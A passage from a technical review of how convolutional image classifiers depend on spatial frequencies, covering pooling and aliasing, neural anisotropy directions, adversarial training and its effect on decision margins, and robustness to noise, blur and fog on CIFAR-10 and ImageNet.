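where v is a single Fourier wave of length 1 and w is Gaussian noise in every direction except v. Each choice of wave gives a separate dataset with 10,000 training images. All the datasets are equally difficult in principle, because they differ only by a rotation. In the main experiment they set ε = 1 and σ = 3, so that the noise in an image is nearly a hundred times as long as the signal.

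Logistic regression classified the test images perfectly for every wave. The convolutional networks succeeded for some waves and failed for others, although all except LeNet fitted the training images almost perfectly. DenseNet-121, the largest of them, generalised for only a few waves. Without the noise, only LeNet still failed for some waves.

The failing networks had memorised noise. A linear classifier can't do this here, because its 1,024 weights are far too few to separate 10,000 randomly labelled examples without using the informative wave. But the size of the convolutional networks doesn't fully explain their failure. An MLP with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, which is also large enough to memorise, generalised perfectly on similar datasets. And when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers from the convolutional networks, which technically increased their capacity,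 test accuracy rose and became similar across frequencies.

Pooling replaces each small group of neighbouring values with a single one, such as their average, and so shrinks the image. A smaller image can hold fewer distinct waves, and some waves that were different before pooling become identical after it. This is called aliasing. If pooling divides the number of pixels D by s, then wave ℓ becomes indistinguishable from the waves at ℓ + M, ℓ + 2M and so on, where M = D/s. The signal at ℓ has to compete with the noise from all of them. Writing m[ℓ] for the fraction of wave ℓ that survives the averaging, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio γ:

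γ²(ℓ) = s · |m[ℓ]|² / ( |m[ℓ + M]|² + … + |m[ℓ + (s − 1)M]|² ).

The best accuracy that any classifier can reach after pooling is

1 − Q( √2 · ε · γ(ℓ) / 2σ ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds z.

When a row of 32 pixels is averaged in pairs, waves with 4 and 12 cycles look the same, but the first keeps 92% of its amplitude and the second only 38%. If the signal is at 4 cycles, the averaging weakens the competing noise more than the signal, and γ is 3.4. With the signal at 12 cycles, the signal is weakened more, and γ falls to 0.59. For ε = σ, the best possible accuracy is 99% with the signal at 4 cycles and 66% with it at 12.

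This limit applies to pooling the raw image. In a real network, convolutional layers come first, and they could filter out the noise at 4 cycles before it merges with the signal at 12. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show with a simplified linear model that gradient descent has trouble finding this solution even though it exists. The speed of learning depends on the ratio

ζ(ℓ) = ε² · m²[ℓ] / (σ² · max m²),

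which compares the curvature of the loss due to the signal with the largest curvature due to noise. When the ratio is small, the noise makes the training oscillate, and progress towards the signal is slow. In the example, the ratio is 5.8 times smaller at 12 cycles than at 4. Their experiments agree that the bias affects speed as well as accuracy. Even with little noise, networks took much longer to fit the training images for some waves than for others.

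The experiment shows that architecture can make some frequencies harder to use, but not that it makes low frequencies the easiest. Although average pooling favours low frequencies, the accuracy of the full networks did not fall steadily as frequency increased, and the pattern differed between architectures. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than margins, so it does not directly test whether average pooling explains the small low-frequency margins on ImageNet.

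### Why convolution singles out waves

The proof by Tsuzuku and Sato that linear convolutional layers respond most strongly to single waves rests on a short calculation. Consider a row of N pixels whose ends join up, and a filter with weights h_j that moves one pixel at a time. If the input is a complex wave with k cycles, the output at pixel n is

Σ_j h_j · e^(2πik(n + j)/N) = ( Σ_j h_j · e^(2πikj/N) ) · e^(2πikn/N).

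The output is the same wave, multiplied by a number that depends on k. Each later layer multiplies it by another number. Energy at one frequency never moves to another, so the wave whose numbers have the largest product produces the strongest response. Tsuzuku and Sato extend the result to batch normalisation and to skip connections, which ResNets use to bypass layers.

A filter that moves s pixels at a time mixes waves whose frequencies differ by multiples of N/s, the same waves that pooling merges.

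Tsuzuku and Sato compared how sensitive convolutional networks and an MLP are to single waves. On CIFAR-10, one fixed wave that shifted no pixel value by more than 10/255 changed between 50.7% and 82.3% of the predictions of four convolutional networks. Random noise with the same limit changed 5.0% to 8.1%. Changing one pixel at a time, even from black to white, changed almost none. On most datasets, the MLP was not comparably sensitive to any frequency, so the sensitivity seems to come from convolution rather than from the images.

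The filter weights determine which wave has the largest product. The network learns these weights from data, so the argument gives no reason to expect a low frequency rather than a high one.

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that the architecture itself favours high frequencies. It relies on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a filter that covers few pixels must respond to a broad range of frequencies. For example, a three-pixel filter with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 blocks waves at the maximum frequency but only halves the amplitude of waves at half that frequency.

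This explains why a network of small filters can't easily ignore a frequency band. It explains less convincingly why a network would rely more on high frequencies, since the decision boundaries on MNIST and ImageNet are far from the images in high-frequency directions. The paper starts from the observation that adversarial changes typically contain high-frequency features. Tsuzuku and Sato found instead that the energy of changes made with the fast gradient sign method lay in the frequencies to which each network was sensitive, which varied with the dataset and the architecture.

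### The network's own directions

The directions in which an architecture most readily separates classes need not be single Fourier waves, which were a convenient choice for testing. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore looked for these directions directly. They created many copies of an architecture with random weights and computed the gradient of each copy's output with respect to the pixels. The directions along which these gradients vary most are, to a good approximation, the ones in which the architecture most readily separates classes. They call the ranked list of these directions the architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs). The calculation requires no training or dataset.

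"Neural Anisotropy Directions" proves that all directions rank equally for logistic regression and for a network with one hidden layer. Convolutional networks have a definite ranking, and their test accuracy fell steadily as the informative direction of the artificial images moved down the ranked neural anisotropy directions (NADs). With enough training images, a ResNet-18 generalised for every direction, so the ranking describes a bias that more data can overcome.

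The NADs of a ResNet-18 combine many separate frequencies and look like combs on a Fourier chart, so NADs are not ordered neatly from low to high frequency. This mixing of frequencies fits Tsuzuku and Sato's result for filters that move several pixels at a time.

The researchers also repeated the flipping experiment on CIFAR-10 with NADs in place of DCT patterns, which moved the content of a network's most preferred direction to its least preferred one. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower than on ordinary images. Swapping the DCT frequencies of CIFAR-10 had lowered test accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.0 points. Both swaps are rotations or reflections that preserve all the information, so neither would affect an MLP. Convolutional networks perform well after the frequency swap because it does not disturb their most preferred directions,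 and this limits what the DCT experiment can prove about architecture.

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extended this work to two classes that no flat boundary can separate. The classes form concentric circles in a plane, and all other directions contain noise. An MLP learned to separate the circles at any orientation of the plane. A standard ResNet-18 seldom generalised when the orientation was random. It succeeded when both axes of the plane lay along directions to which the untrained architecture was sensitive, and failed when only one did.

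Movahedi and colleagues also analysed how a network's sensitivity changes at the start of training. In simple networks, the change follows the covariance of the training data (how strongly the data vary in each direction), projected onto the directions to which the untrained network already responds. Sensitivity therefore grows in directions where the data vary and the architecture allows it. They derive this only for the start of training but hypothesise that it holds for the rest, with supporting experiments on artificial data and CIFAR-10.

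If the hypothesis is right, the data and the architecture together determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so ordinary training would raise sensitivity there first. Training on the flipped dataset would raise it at high frequencies first, as long as the architecture responds to both ranges. The two results would then be imperfect mirror images because the architecture responds more strongly to one range than to the other.

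### The order of learning

Spectral bias, the tendency to fit slowly varying functions first, could favour low spatial frequencies only indirectly, because classes can differ more at those frequencies. Swapping the frequencies preserves all distances between images, so a function that separates the flipped classes can vary just as slowly as one that separates the originals. The margins roughly follow the data in the flipped datasets, which is consistent with this indirect effect.

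On the one-wave datasets, some waves are easier for convolutional networks than others. Spectral bias predicts no such difference, because the function that solves the task is linear and equally smooth for every wave. The difference has to come from the architecture.

A poisoning experiment in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* shows how architecture can influence which features a network learns. The researchers added an artificial clue to every CIFAR-10 training image by replacing its content along two neighbouring NADs with values of ±0.05 that encoded the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on unaltered ones. Accuracy was very low when the clue lay along the first NADs, because the network had relied on it and ignored most of the real features. When an equally strong and reliable clue lay along the last NADs, the network learned the real features and generalised almost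 perfectly.

The data also affect the order of learning. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) studies convolutional networks without nonlinear steps. These networks learn, in rapid and separate stages, the main patterns that distinguish the classes, and they use only the strongest frequencies of each pattern. The training images determine the patterns, and convolution makes the network handle them as frequencies. Deep nonlinear networks also learned in ordered stages, but they picked up further structure that the paper's theory doesn't cover.

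*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) comes closest to separating the energy of a frequency from the information it carries. It describes each Fourier wave in an image by its amplitude (its strength) and its phase (the position of its crests). If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels correlate, and phases carry the rest of the information, including edges.

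Ricci and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace. During training they tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first it did about equally well on both, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the phase-swapped patches, which means it had begun to use phases. They distinguish this order from spectral bias, because amplitudes come before phases at every frequency.

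A second experiment removed the class information from the amplitudes in two ways. One version set every amplitude to one, which gives all frequencies equal energy. The other gave both classes the amplitudes of cotton, which keeps most of the energy at low frequencies. In both versions, only the phases distinguished the classes. Learning started much earlier with the cotton amplitudes. A ResNet-18 showed the same effect on CIFAR-100 and on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. So how energy is spread over the frequencies affects how fast a network learns, even when the amplitudes contain no information about the class.

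Their theory, for a single neuron, estimates the size of the effect. If all frequencies have equal energy, finding a signal hidden in the phases takes on the order of N³ training examples, where N is the number of pixels. If energy is concentrated in a few frequencies and the signal lies at one of them, the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than N. They prove the first result and present the second as a conjecture backed by calculations. Near the start of training, the part of the loss that reveals the signal is proportional to λ², where λ is the energy at the signal's frequency. Since energy in photographs falls roughly with the square of frequency, this part would be 4⁴ = 256 times smaller for a signal at four times the frequency.

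Ricci and colleagues measured the loss during training, not the margins after it, and a late start need not have a lasting effect if training continues for long enough. But the usual classification loss gives each image less influence the more confidently the network classifies it correctly. Once the low frequencies are enough to classify nearly every training digit with confidence, little gradient remains for learning the high ones. This could turn an early advantage in learning into a permanent difference in margin on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where the low frequencies are not quite enough, a useful gradient for learning the rest would remain for longer.

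## Adversarial training: the largest gain in margin is at high frequencies

Adversarial training moves each training image only slightly, often too little for a person to notice, yet it changes the margins a great deal. At each training step, an attack looks for the small change to each image that most raises the network's loss. The network then trains on the changed image with the original label. In symbols, the training problem is

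min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the sum runs over the training images. The radius r limits the length of the change δ.

Neither the minimum nor the maximum has a formula, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues alternate between approximating one and the other. For the maximum they use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves δ a fixed distance along the gradient of the loss and shortens it to length r if it is longer. For the minimum they train on the changed images with ordinary gradient descent. PGD searches for the change of length at most r that increases the loss most, whereas DeepFool searches for the shortest change that alters the classifier's answer.

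### Margins after adversarial training

The table shows one network per dataset. "Clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Dataset | Network | Radius | PGD steps | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 2 | 7 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 1 | 7 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
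| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3 | 20 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Changes of these lengths, spread evenly over an image, would shift each value by about 0.07 on MNIST, 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.008 on ImageNet.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then measured the margins in the same DCT windows. The margins were much larger than in standard networks, and on all three datasets the increase was largest at high frequencies. The pattern changed most on CIFAR-10, where standard networks have small margins at every frequency. After adversarial training, the margins rise towards the high frequencies, as they do on the other two datasets. Training and test images again gave similar results.

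On MNIST and ImageNet, the high-frequency margins were already large before adversarial training, so an equal proportional gain at every frequency would be enough to make the absolute gain largest at high frequencies. For example, if margins of 2 and 20 both double, the first grows by 2 and the second by 20. This caveat doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where the original margins were roughly even across frequencies.

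Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues are also surprised that training with changes of length 3 affects a boundary already much farther away. Part of the surprise may come from the small size of the blocks. The highest-frequency quarter of the ImageNet DCT table contains 49 blocks of 16 × 16. If a linear classifier had equal weights there, its margin in the whole quarter would be a seventh of its margin in one block. A margin of 20 in a single block would then mean a margin of about 3 in the quarter, within the attack's reach.

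Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also repeated adversarial training on the flipped datasets, adapting the attack to search the same set of changes as before, expressed in the swapped frequencies. The margins again flipped with the data, and this time the reversal was visible on CIFAR-10 too.

Judging by accuracy, the architecture seems to matter more in adversarial training than in standard training. On CIFAR-10, the swap lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy under attack from 54.86% to 42.32%, and the other two networks lost about 15 points each. In standard training, the swap lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points. The swap should not affect a fully connected network, so convolution seems to make robust features harder to learn when they lie at high frequencies. However, nobody tuned the training for the flipped images. On MNIST, the swap made little difference.

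### Low-frequency changes, high-frequency invariance

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also recorded the changes PGD made to the images while they trained the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121. Throughout training, nearly all of the energy of these changes was at low frequencies. Yet the changes affected the margins most at high frequencies, which are orthogonal to the low ones. The researchers conclude that small changes in some directions can make a network invariant in others.

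A linear classifier can reproduce this pattern without any unusual sensitivity to the training data. Suppose two classes differ on one low and one high frequency. Their averages are ±3 on the low frequency and ±0.3 on the high one, and individual images vary around these averages with standard deviations of 3 and 0.3. The two frequencies are then equally informative. For Gaussian variation, the weights that classify the most examples correctly under the worst change of length r are

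w_j = μ_j / (σ_j² + c), with c chosen so that c‖w‖ = r,

where μ_j is the class average and σ_j the standard deviation at frequency j. Ordinary training corresponds to c = 0. The margins in this table are for an image at the class average.

| | No attack in training | Training radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the low frequency | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the high frequency | 3.33 | 0.10 |
| Margin at the low frequency | 6.0 | 3.1 |
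| Margin at the high frequency | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 85% |
| Accuracy under attack at radius 0.8 | 32% | 77% |

The constant c has the most effect where σ_j² is small, so adversarial training mainly reduces the weight on the high frequency. The worst change is parallel to the weight vector, so 87% of its energy is now at the low frequency, up from 1% before adversarial training. In this example, the small high-frequency weight causes both the low-frequency attack and the high-frequency invariance.

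An attack can therefore discourage the use of high frequencies even if it rarely changes them. If the network began to rely on fine detail, the attack could exploit that detail at the next step, and the loss would rise. Real networks are more complicated than this example, and their measured low-frequency margins rose, whereas the example's falls.

### Two features, one large and one small

To explain how small shifts could have large effects, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built an artificial dataset with two informative directions. Each example has 100 numbers and the form

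x = U(x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃),

where U is a random rotation, as in their earlier artificial data. The first number is a small feature, x₁ = εy, where y is the label, +1 or −1. The second is a large, repeating feature:

x₂ = 20k for class +1, and x₂ = 20(k + ½) for class −1,

where k is a random whole number from −3 to 2. The other 98 numbers, x₃, are noise with standard deviation 1.

Either feature alone identifies the class without error. Along the large feature, the classes alternate every 10 units, starting with class +1 at −60 and class −1 at −50 and ending at 50, so a network that uses only this feature needs 11 separate boundaries. Along the small feature, one flat boundary is enough, but the classes are only 2ε apart.

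They trained the same ten-layer MLP as in their earlier experiment on versions of the dataset with different values of ε. Below 0.2, the network was almost invariant to the small feature and used the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the small feature and separated the classes with a roughly flat boundary. Changing the random seed made no difference. Overfitting can't explain which feature the network used, since it classified every test example correctly on both sides of the switch. For ε below 0.5, a small amount of weight decay kept the network from learning the task at all, rather than helping it find the flat boundary.

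Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions in which all examples of a class lie in one connected region, joined by straight paths where possible. When ε is very small, such paths run almost parallel to the boundary, and the solution is hard to find. They present this as a hypothesis and leave open whether other biases could cause the same switch.

The dataset shows that moving training examples by a few tenths along one direction can remove boundaries along a perpendicular one. But it is seriously mismatched as a model of adversarial training, because the switch gives the network a much smaller margin, while adversarial training makes margins larger. At the switch, the classes are about 1 apart on the small feature, so a boundary halfway between them is about 0.5 from each example. Boundaries halfway between the alternating groups would have been 5 away.

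One can also read the example in reverse. An attack that blurred the small feature could push the network back to the large one and increase its margin. The network would then become invariant along the direction that the attack had changed, whereas on CIFAR-10 the attack changed mostly low frequencies and the margin grew most at high ones. Training the MLP adversarially on the example's dataset would show which reading is correct, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report only ordinary training.

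### Moving a hundred images

Their next experiment used real images. They took a ResNet-18 with 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and randomly picked 100 of its 50,000 training images. They used DeepFool to find the smallest change to each image that altered the network's prediction. They then replaced the 100 images with the changed versions, kept the original labels, and trained the network a little further on the full dataset. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

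The distance to the boundary along the original DeepFool direction increased greatly for the 100 moved images. It did not change nearly as much for 1,000 training images that had not been moved. DeepFool puts an image only just past the boundary, so a tiny shift of the boundary would have been enough to classify the moved images correctly, but the boundary around them shifted much farther.

This is good evidence that a few images can reshape the boundary near them, but a local effect doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training also enlarges the margins of test images, which are never perturbed during training. Adversarial training perturbs every training image repeatedly, and many local changes might add up to a general one, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also measured distance along each image's own DeepFool direction rather than in frequency bands.

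According to the paper's abstract, sensitivity of this kind is "precisely the mechanism" that adversarial training uses. Its two analogies make the idea plausible but don't establish it. A more direct test would be to confine the training changes to low frequencies and check whether the network still became robust at high ones.

### Training against one band at a time

Maiya and colleagues trained networks against attacks restricted to one of four equal frequency bands, then attacked the trained networks in each band. They also trained 64 networks per dataset, each against attacks at a single block frequency, and tested each network at all 64 frequencies.

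The networks were robust to attacks at the frequencies used in training, including low frequencies. Networks trained against middle or high frequencies withstood attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while those trained against low frequencies were robust over a narrower range. This is evidence against the idea that low-frequency changes alone are enough to produce invariance at high frequencies.

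A second experiment adjusted the balance between low and high frequencies gradually. At each attack step, Maiya and colleagues combined two changes,

λ · α · sgn(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sgn(g_high),

where g_low and g_high are the parts of the gradient in the lower and upper halves of the 64 block frequencies, α is the step size, and sgn keeps only the sign of each pixel's value. They trained ten networks with different values of λ. On CIFAR-10, robustness first rose as λ gave more weight to low frequencies, then fell steeply. On ImageNet it fell steeply at λ = 0.9, which Maiya and colleagues attribute to neglect of the frequencies just above the middle.

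So being able to attack high frequencies matters on CIFAR-10, even if an unrestricted attack rarely does so. This fits the linear example, in which the attack keeps the network from relying on fine detail. The two papers aren't exactly comparable, because Maiya and colleagues capped the change at each pixel and used a ResNet-18, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues capped the Euclidean length and recorded the changes for a DenseNet-121. When the attack takes signs, some energy leaks into high frequencies. This should have helped the networks trained against low-frequency attacks, yet their protection was still narrower.

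### Does adversarial training move a network towards low frequencies?

Several measurements on CIFAR-10 indicate that adversarial training increases the margin most at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues ran PGD attacks on a standard and an adversarially trained WideResNet and averaged the Fourier spectra of the successful perturbations. The energy was spread evenly over the spectrum for the standard network, but concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as it is in natural images. Their Fourier heat maps also showed that adversarial training made the network far more robust to single high-frequency waves, but somewhat less robust to those of the very lowest frequencies.

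That small loss doesn't necessarily contradict the DCT margins, which rose even at low frequencies, because a heat map tests each wave separately rather than the most effective mixture of waves in a band.

Maiya and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not always shift a network's sensitivity from high to low frequencies. In their gradient measurements, it did so for CIFAR-10 networks. But the sensitivity of TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks was already in the low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated it further there.

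Attacks at single frequencies showed the same contrast. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reversed the order, making low-frequency attacks the more effective ones. On the two larger datasets, it improved robustness across the spectrum but did not change the overall trend.

The disagreement is mostly about what "shift" means. An ImageNet network's distance to the decision boundary can increase most at high frequencies even if its nearest boundaries are at low frequencies before and after adversarial training. The objection does apply to inferring from CIFAR-10 that standard networks generally depend on fine detail until they are adversarially trained.

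*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* tested in 2025 which frequencies make an attack effective, using hybrid images that combine the low frequencies of an attacked CIFAR-10 image with the high frequencies of the original, or the reverse. Most of the attack's effect came from middle and high frequencies on a standard ResNet-18, but from low and middle frequencies on an adversarially trained one. Attacks on the robust network still had more high-frequency energy than natural images do, so adversarial training had reduced the network's sensitivity to fine detail but not eliminated it.

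Noise experiments complicate the simple low-frequency account. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured the range of frequencies at which added noise impairs recognition. This range was two to four times as wide in neural networks as in humans, and adversarial training widened it further even though it made the networks more robust. The range may have grown at its low end, which would fit the small loss on Yin and colleagues' heat map.

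### Is the shift a cause of robustness?

Reducing a network's sensitivity to high frequencies doesn't always make it robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports an example that uses diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. A simple classifier can recognise CIFAR-10 images from these models' internal features. Like an adversarially trained network, this classifier is relatively insensitive to high frequencies. It withstood small attacks better than a standard network, but needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones.

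Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tried to change the frequencies directly. They began with ImageNet networks that earlier work had made more robust by training them to match activity in the human visual cortex. Across these and several control networks, robustness correlated almost perfectly with the share of an attack's energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.98). It also correlated positively with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and negatively with the share above 56 cycles (−0.81).

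They then trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases, or wave positions, of frequencies outside the chosen band, which destroys the shapes those frequencies carry but preserves their energy. The networks came to rely more on the intended frequencies, but those trained to rely on 28 to 56 cycles became less robust despite the near-perfect correlation. Training networks to rely on low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, although it changed the spectrum far more than matching brain activity had. Networks trained to rely on both bands were also less robust than the baseline.

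Shao and colleagues conclude that the altered spectrum is probably a by-product of learning better features. None of their networks had adversarial training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to networks that did. But it weakens any argument that infers a cause of robustness from a robust network's spectrum alone, because a network can rely on the right frequencies and still use fragile patterns within them.

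### The cost in accuracy

In the experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by one percentage point for LeNet on MNIST, ten points for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and eighteen points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The clean accuracy of Yin and colleagues' WideResNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.26% to 87.25%.

Losing useful high-frequency information could explain part of the drop in clean accuracy, as in the linear example. But in Maiya and colleagues' experiments on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, clean accuracy fell and robustness rose as the training attack gave more weight to low frequencies. On these datasets, much of the drop seems to come from defending the frequencies that the network relies on most. CIFAR-10 was again the exception, as favouring high frequencies in the attack did not improve clean accuracy there.

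Adversarial training has since come to reduce accuracy on clean images much less. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports 95.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 72.03% under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It trained on 50 million synthetic images, with an extra penalty that aligned its features with those of a diffusion model. In the same comparison, a conventional adversarially trained WideResNet that used no synthetic images reached 84.62% and 55.27%.

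On ImageNet, the same method gave a vision transformer 76.86% clean accuracy and 55.53% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255. This clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the standard ResNet-50 in the table, but the transformer started from much stronger pretrained weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ImageNet models can now be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

### Excessive invariance

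Very large margins can also lead to errors that clean accuracy may not reveal. A network with such margins may keep its prediction even when a change alters the image's true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such images invariance-based adversarial examples. In an ordinary adversarial example, the network's prediction changes but the true label does not.

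They made these examples from MNIST digits by finding a similar digit of another class, aligning the two, and moving the first towards the second within a set limit. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically made images and 88% of those that one of the researchers edited by hand.

On the automatically made images that people now labeled differently, a standard ResNet-18 agreed with the new label 51% of the time. A network adversarially trained with Euclidean radius 2, the radius Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used on MNIST, agreed only 19% of the time. The changes to these images were larger than that radius, so the network had become invariant to more than its training required. Among other networks trained with different per-pixel limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

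Even provable robustness didn't help. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 50 images edited by hand within that limit, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the true label.

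A network can learn such invariance without losing test accuracy because MNIST digits are unusually uniform. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly reliable sign of an 8, and small changes to the pixels barely affect the count. The count would be a poor sign across all the ways people might write digits. Tramèr and colleagues call features like this overly robust. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that ordinary adversarial training gave none of its models high robustness to both kinds of example.

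The evidence for photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by a change of length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. No single radius can treat both changes correctly. The ResNet-50 in the table was trained with radius 3, well below 19, but a shorter change could be enough to replace a smaller object.

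A network can have large margins at high frequencies without being excessively invariant. Turning a 3 into a 5 means moving strokes, which changes low and high frequencies together, and Tramèr and colleagues did not separate the two. One could find the smallest change within each DCT band that makes people relabel a digit and compare it with the network's margin in that band. The network would be excessively invariant in any band where its margin was larger than that change.

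## Noise, blur, fog and low-frequency changes: what the margins imply for robustness

Photographs also change by accident, as when a sensor adds noise, a lens blurs the image, or fog reduces contrast. Researchers call these changes common corruptions and usually test classifiers against them on the benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 corruptions to ordinary test images at five levels of severity.

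Margins support only a loose prediction of how noise and fog affect a network. If the network is insensitive to fine detail and sensitive to coarse content, noise should do it little harm, because most of the energy of noise is at high frequencies. Fog, a coarse change of light and shade, should do more. The prediction is loose because a corruption is a large change in a direction that nobody chose for its effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, for example, has a length of about 39 on a 224-pixel colour photograph, which is comparable to the largest ImageNet margins in single DCT blocks.

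### Training on noise

Yin and colleagues compared standard networks with networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.4 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, trained on noise | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, trained on noise |
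|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | – | – | – | 44.9% | 69.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 50.9% | 57.4% |

Training on noise greatly improved performance on noisy images but seriously reduced it under fog and low contrast, on both datasets. To explain this, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original image from its corrupted version and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it has a lot of high-frequency energy compared with a natural image. Fog and lowered contrast mostly change low frequencies. On their account, training on noise makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low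 ones, so low-frequency changes do more damage. Adversarial training, which enlarges the margins most at high frequencies, also reduced performance under fog.

A test with filtered noise supports them. When the noise had a length of 8 and covered only the lowest 3 × 3 frequencies, the standard CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as the other two networks. With high-frequency noise, it did far worse than they did.

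The standard networks' robustness only partly matches their margin curves. Of the two networks, only the ImageNet one has its nearest boundaries at low frequencies, and it lost more accuracy than the CIFAR-10 network under fog (19 percentage points versus 6) and low contrast (32 versus 14). But it also lost 31 points under Gaussian noise, so its large margins at high frequencies did not protect it from noise.

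An average can hide the losses. The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error and averages the ratios:

mCE = (1/K) Σ (error on corruption k) / (baseline error on corruption k), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%, but its mean corruption error (mCE) was 108%, worse than the baseline's 100%. mCE measures error on each corruption relative to the baseline, so an increase weighs more heavily where the standard network makes few errors. In fog, error rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a factor of 2.7.

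### Filtering the input

Filtering the input is a more direct way to change which frequencies a network uses. Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network, keeping frequencies up to 7 cycles per image. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% under Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% under shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog.

Modas found a similar pattern when he trained a ResNet-18 on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images and left the test images unfiltered. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose from 72.5% to 79.8%, but accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.2% on fog and from 76.1% to 68.8% on contrast. He warns that the gain may be specific to CIFAR-10, because ImageNet networks are already insensitive to high frequencies, so the filter helps them less.

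Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results support his claim on average but not for every corruption. A low-pass filter at 22 cycles per image raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 points for their CIFAR-10 filter. But under glass blur it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 60.0%, which would not have happened if the network were invariant to the frequencies the filter removed.

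Their high-pass filter for ImageNet, by their definition, removes only the waves that don't vary horizontally or don't vary vertically, less than 1% of the total. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on clean images and also lowered it under every kind of noise and blur. But accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast. (The paper's text says that high-pass filtering reduced accuracy on all corruptions, which is true only of its CIFAR-10 results.) Much of the damage that fog does to a standard ImageNet network thus seems to come from changes to a few very low frequencies.

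Images in which fine texture identifies the class show this even more strongly. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on images of tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Fog affected a CIFAR-10 network much less, as would be expected if that network relies on a wider range of frequencies.

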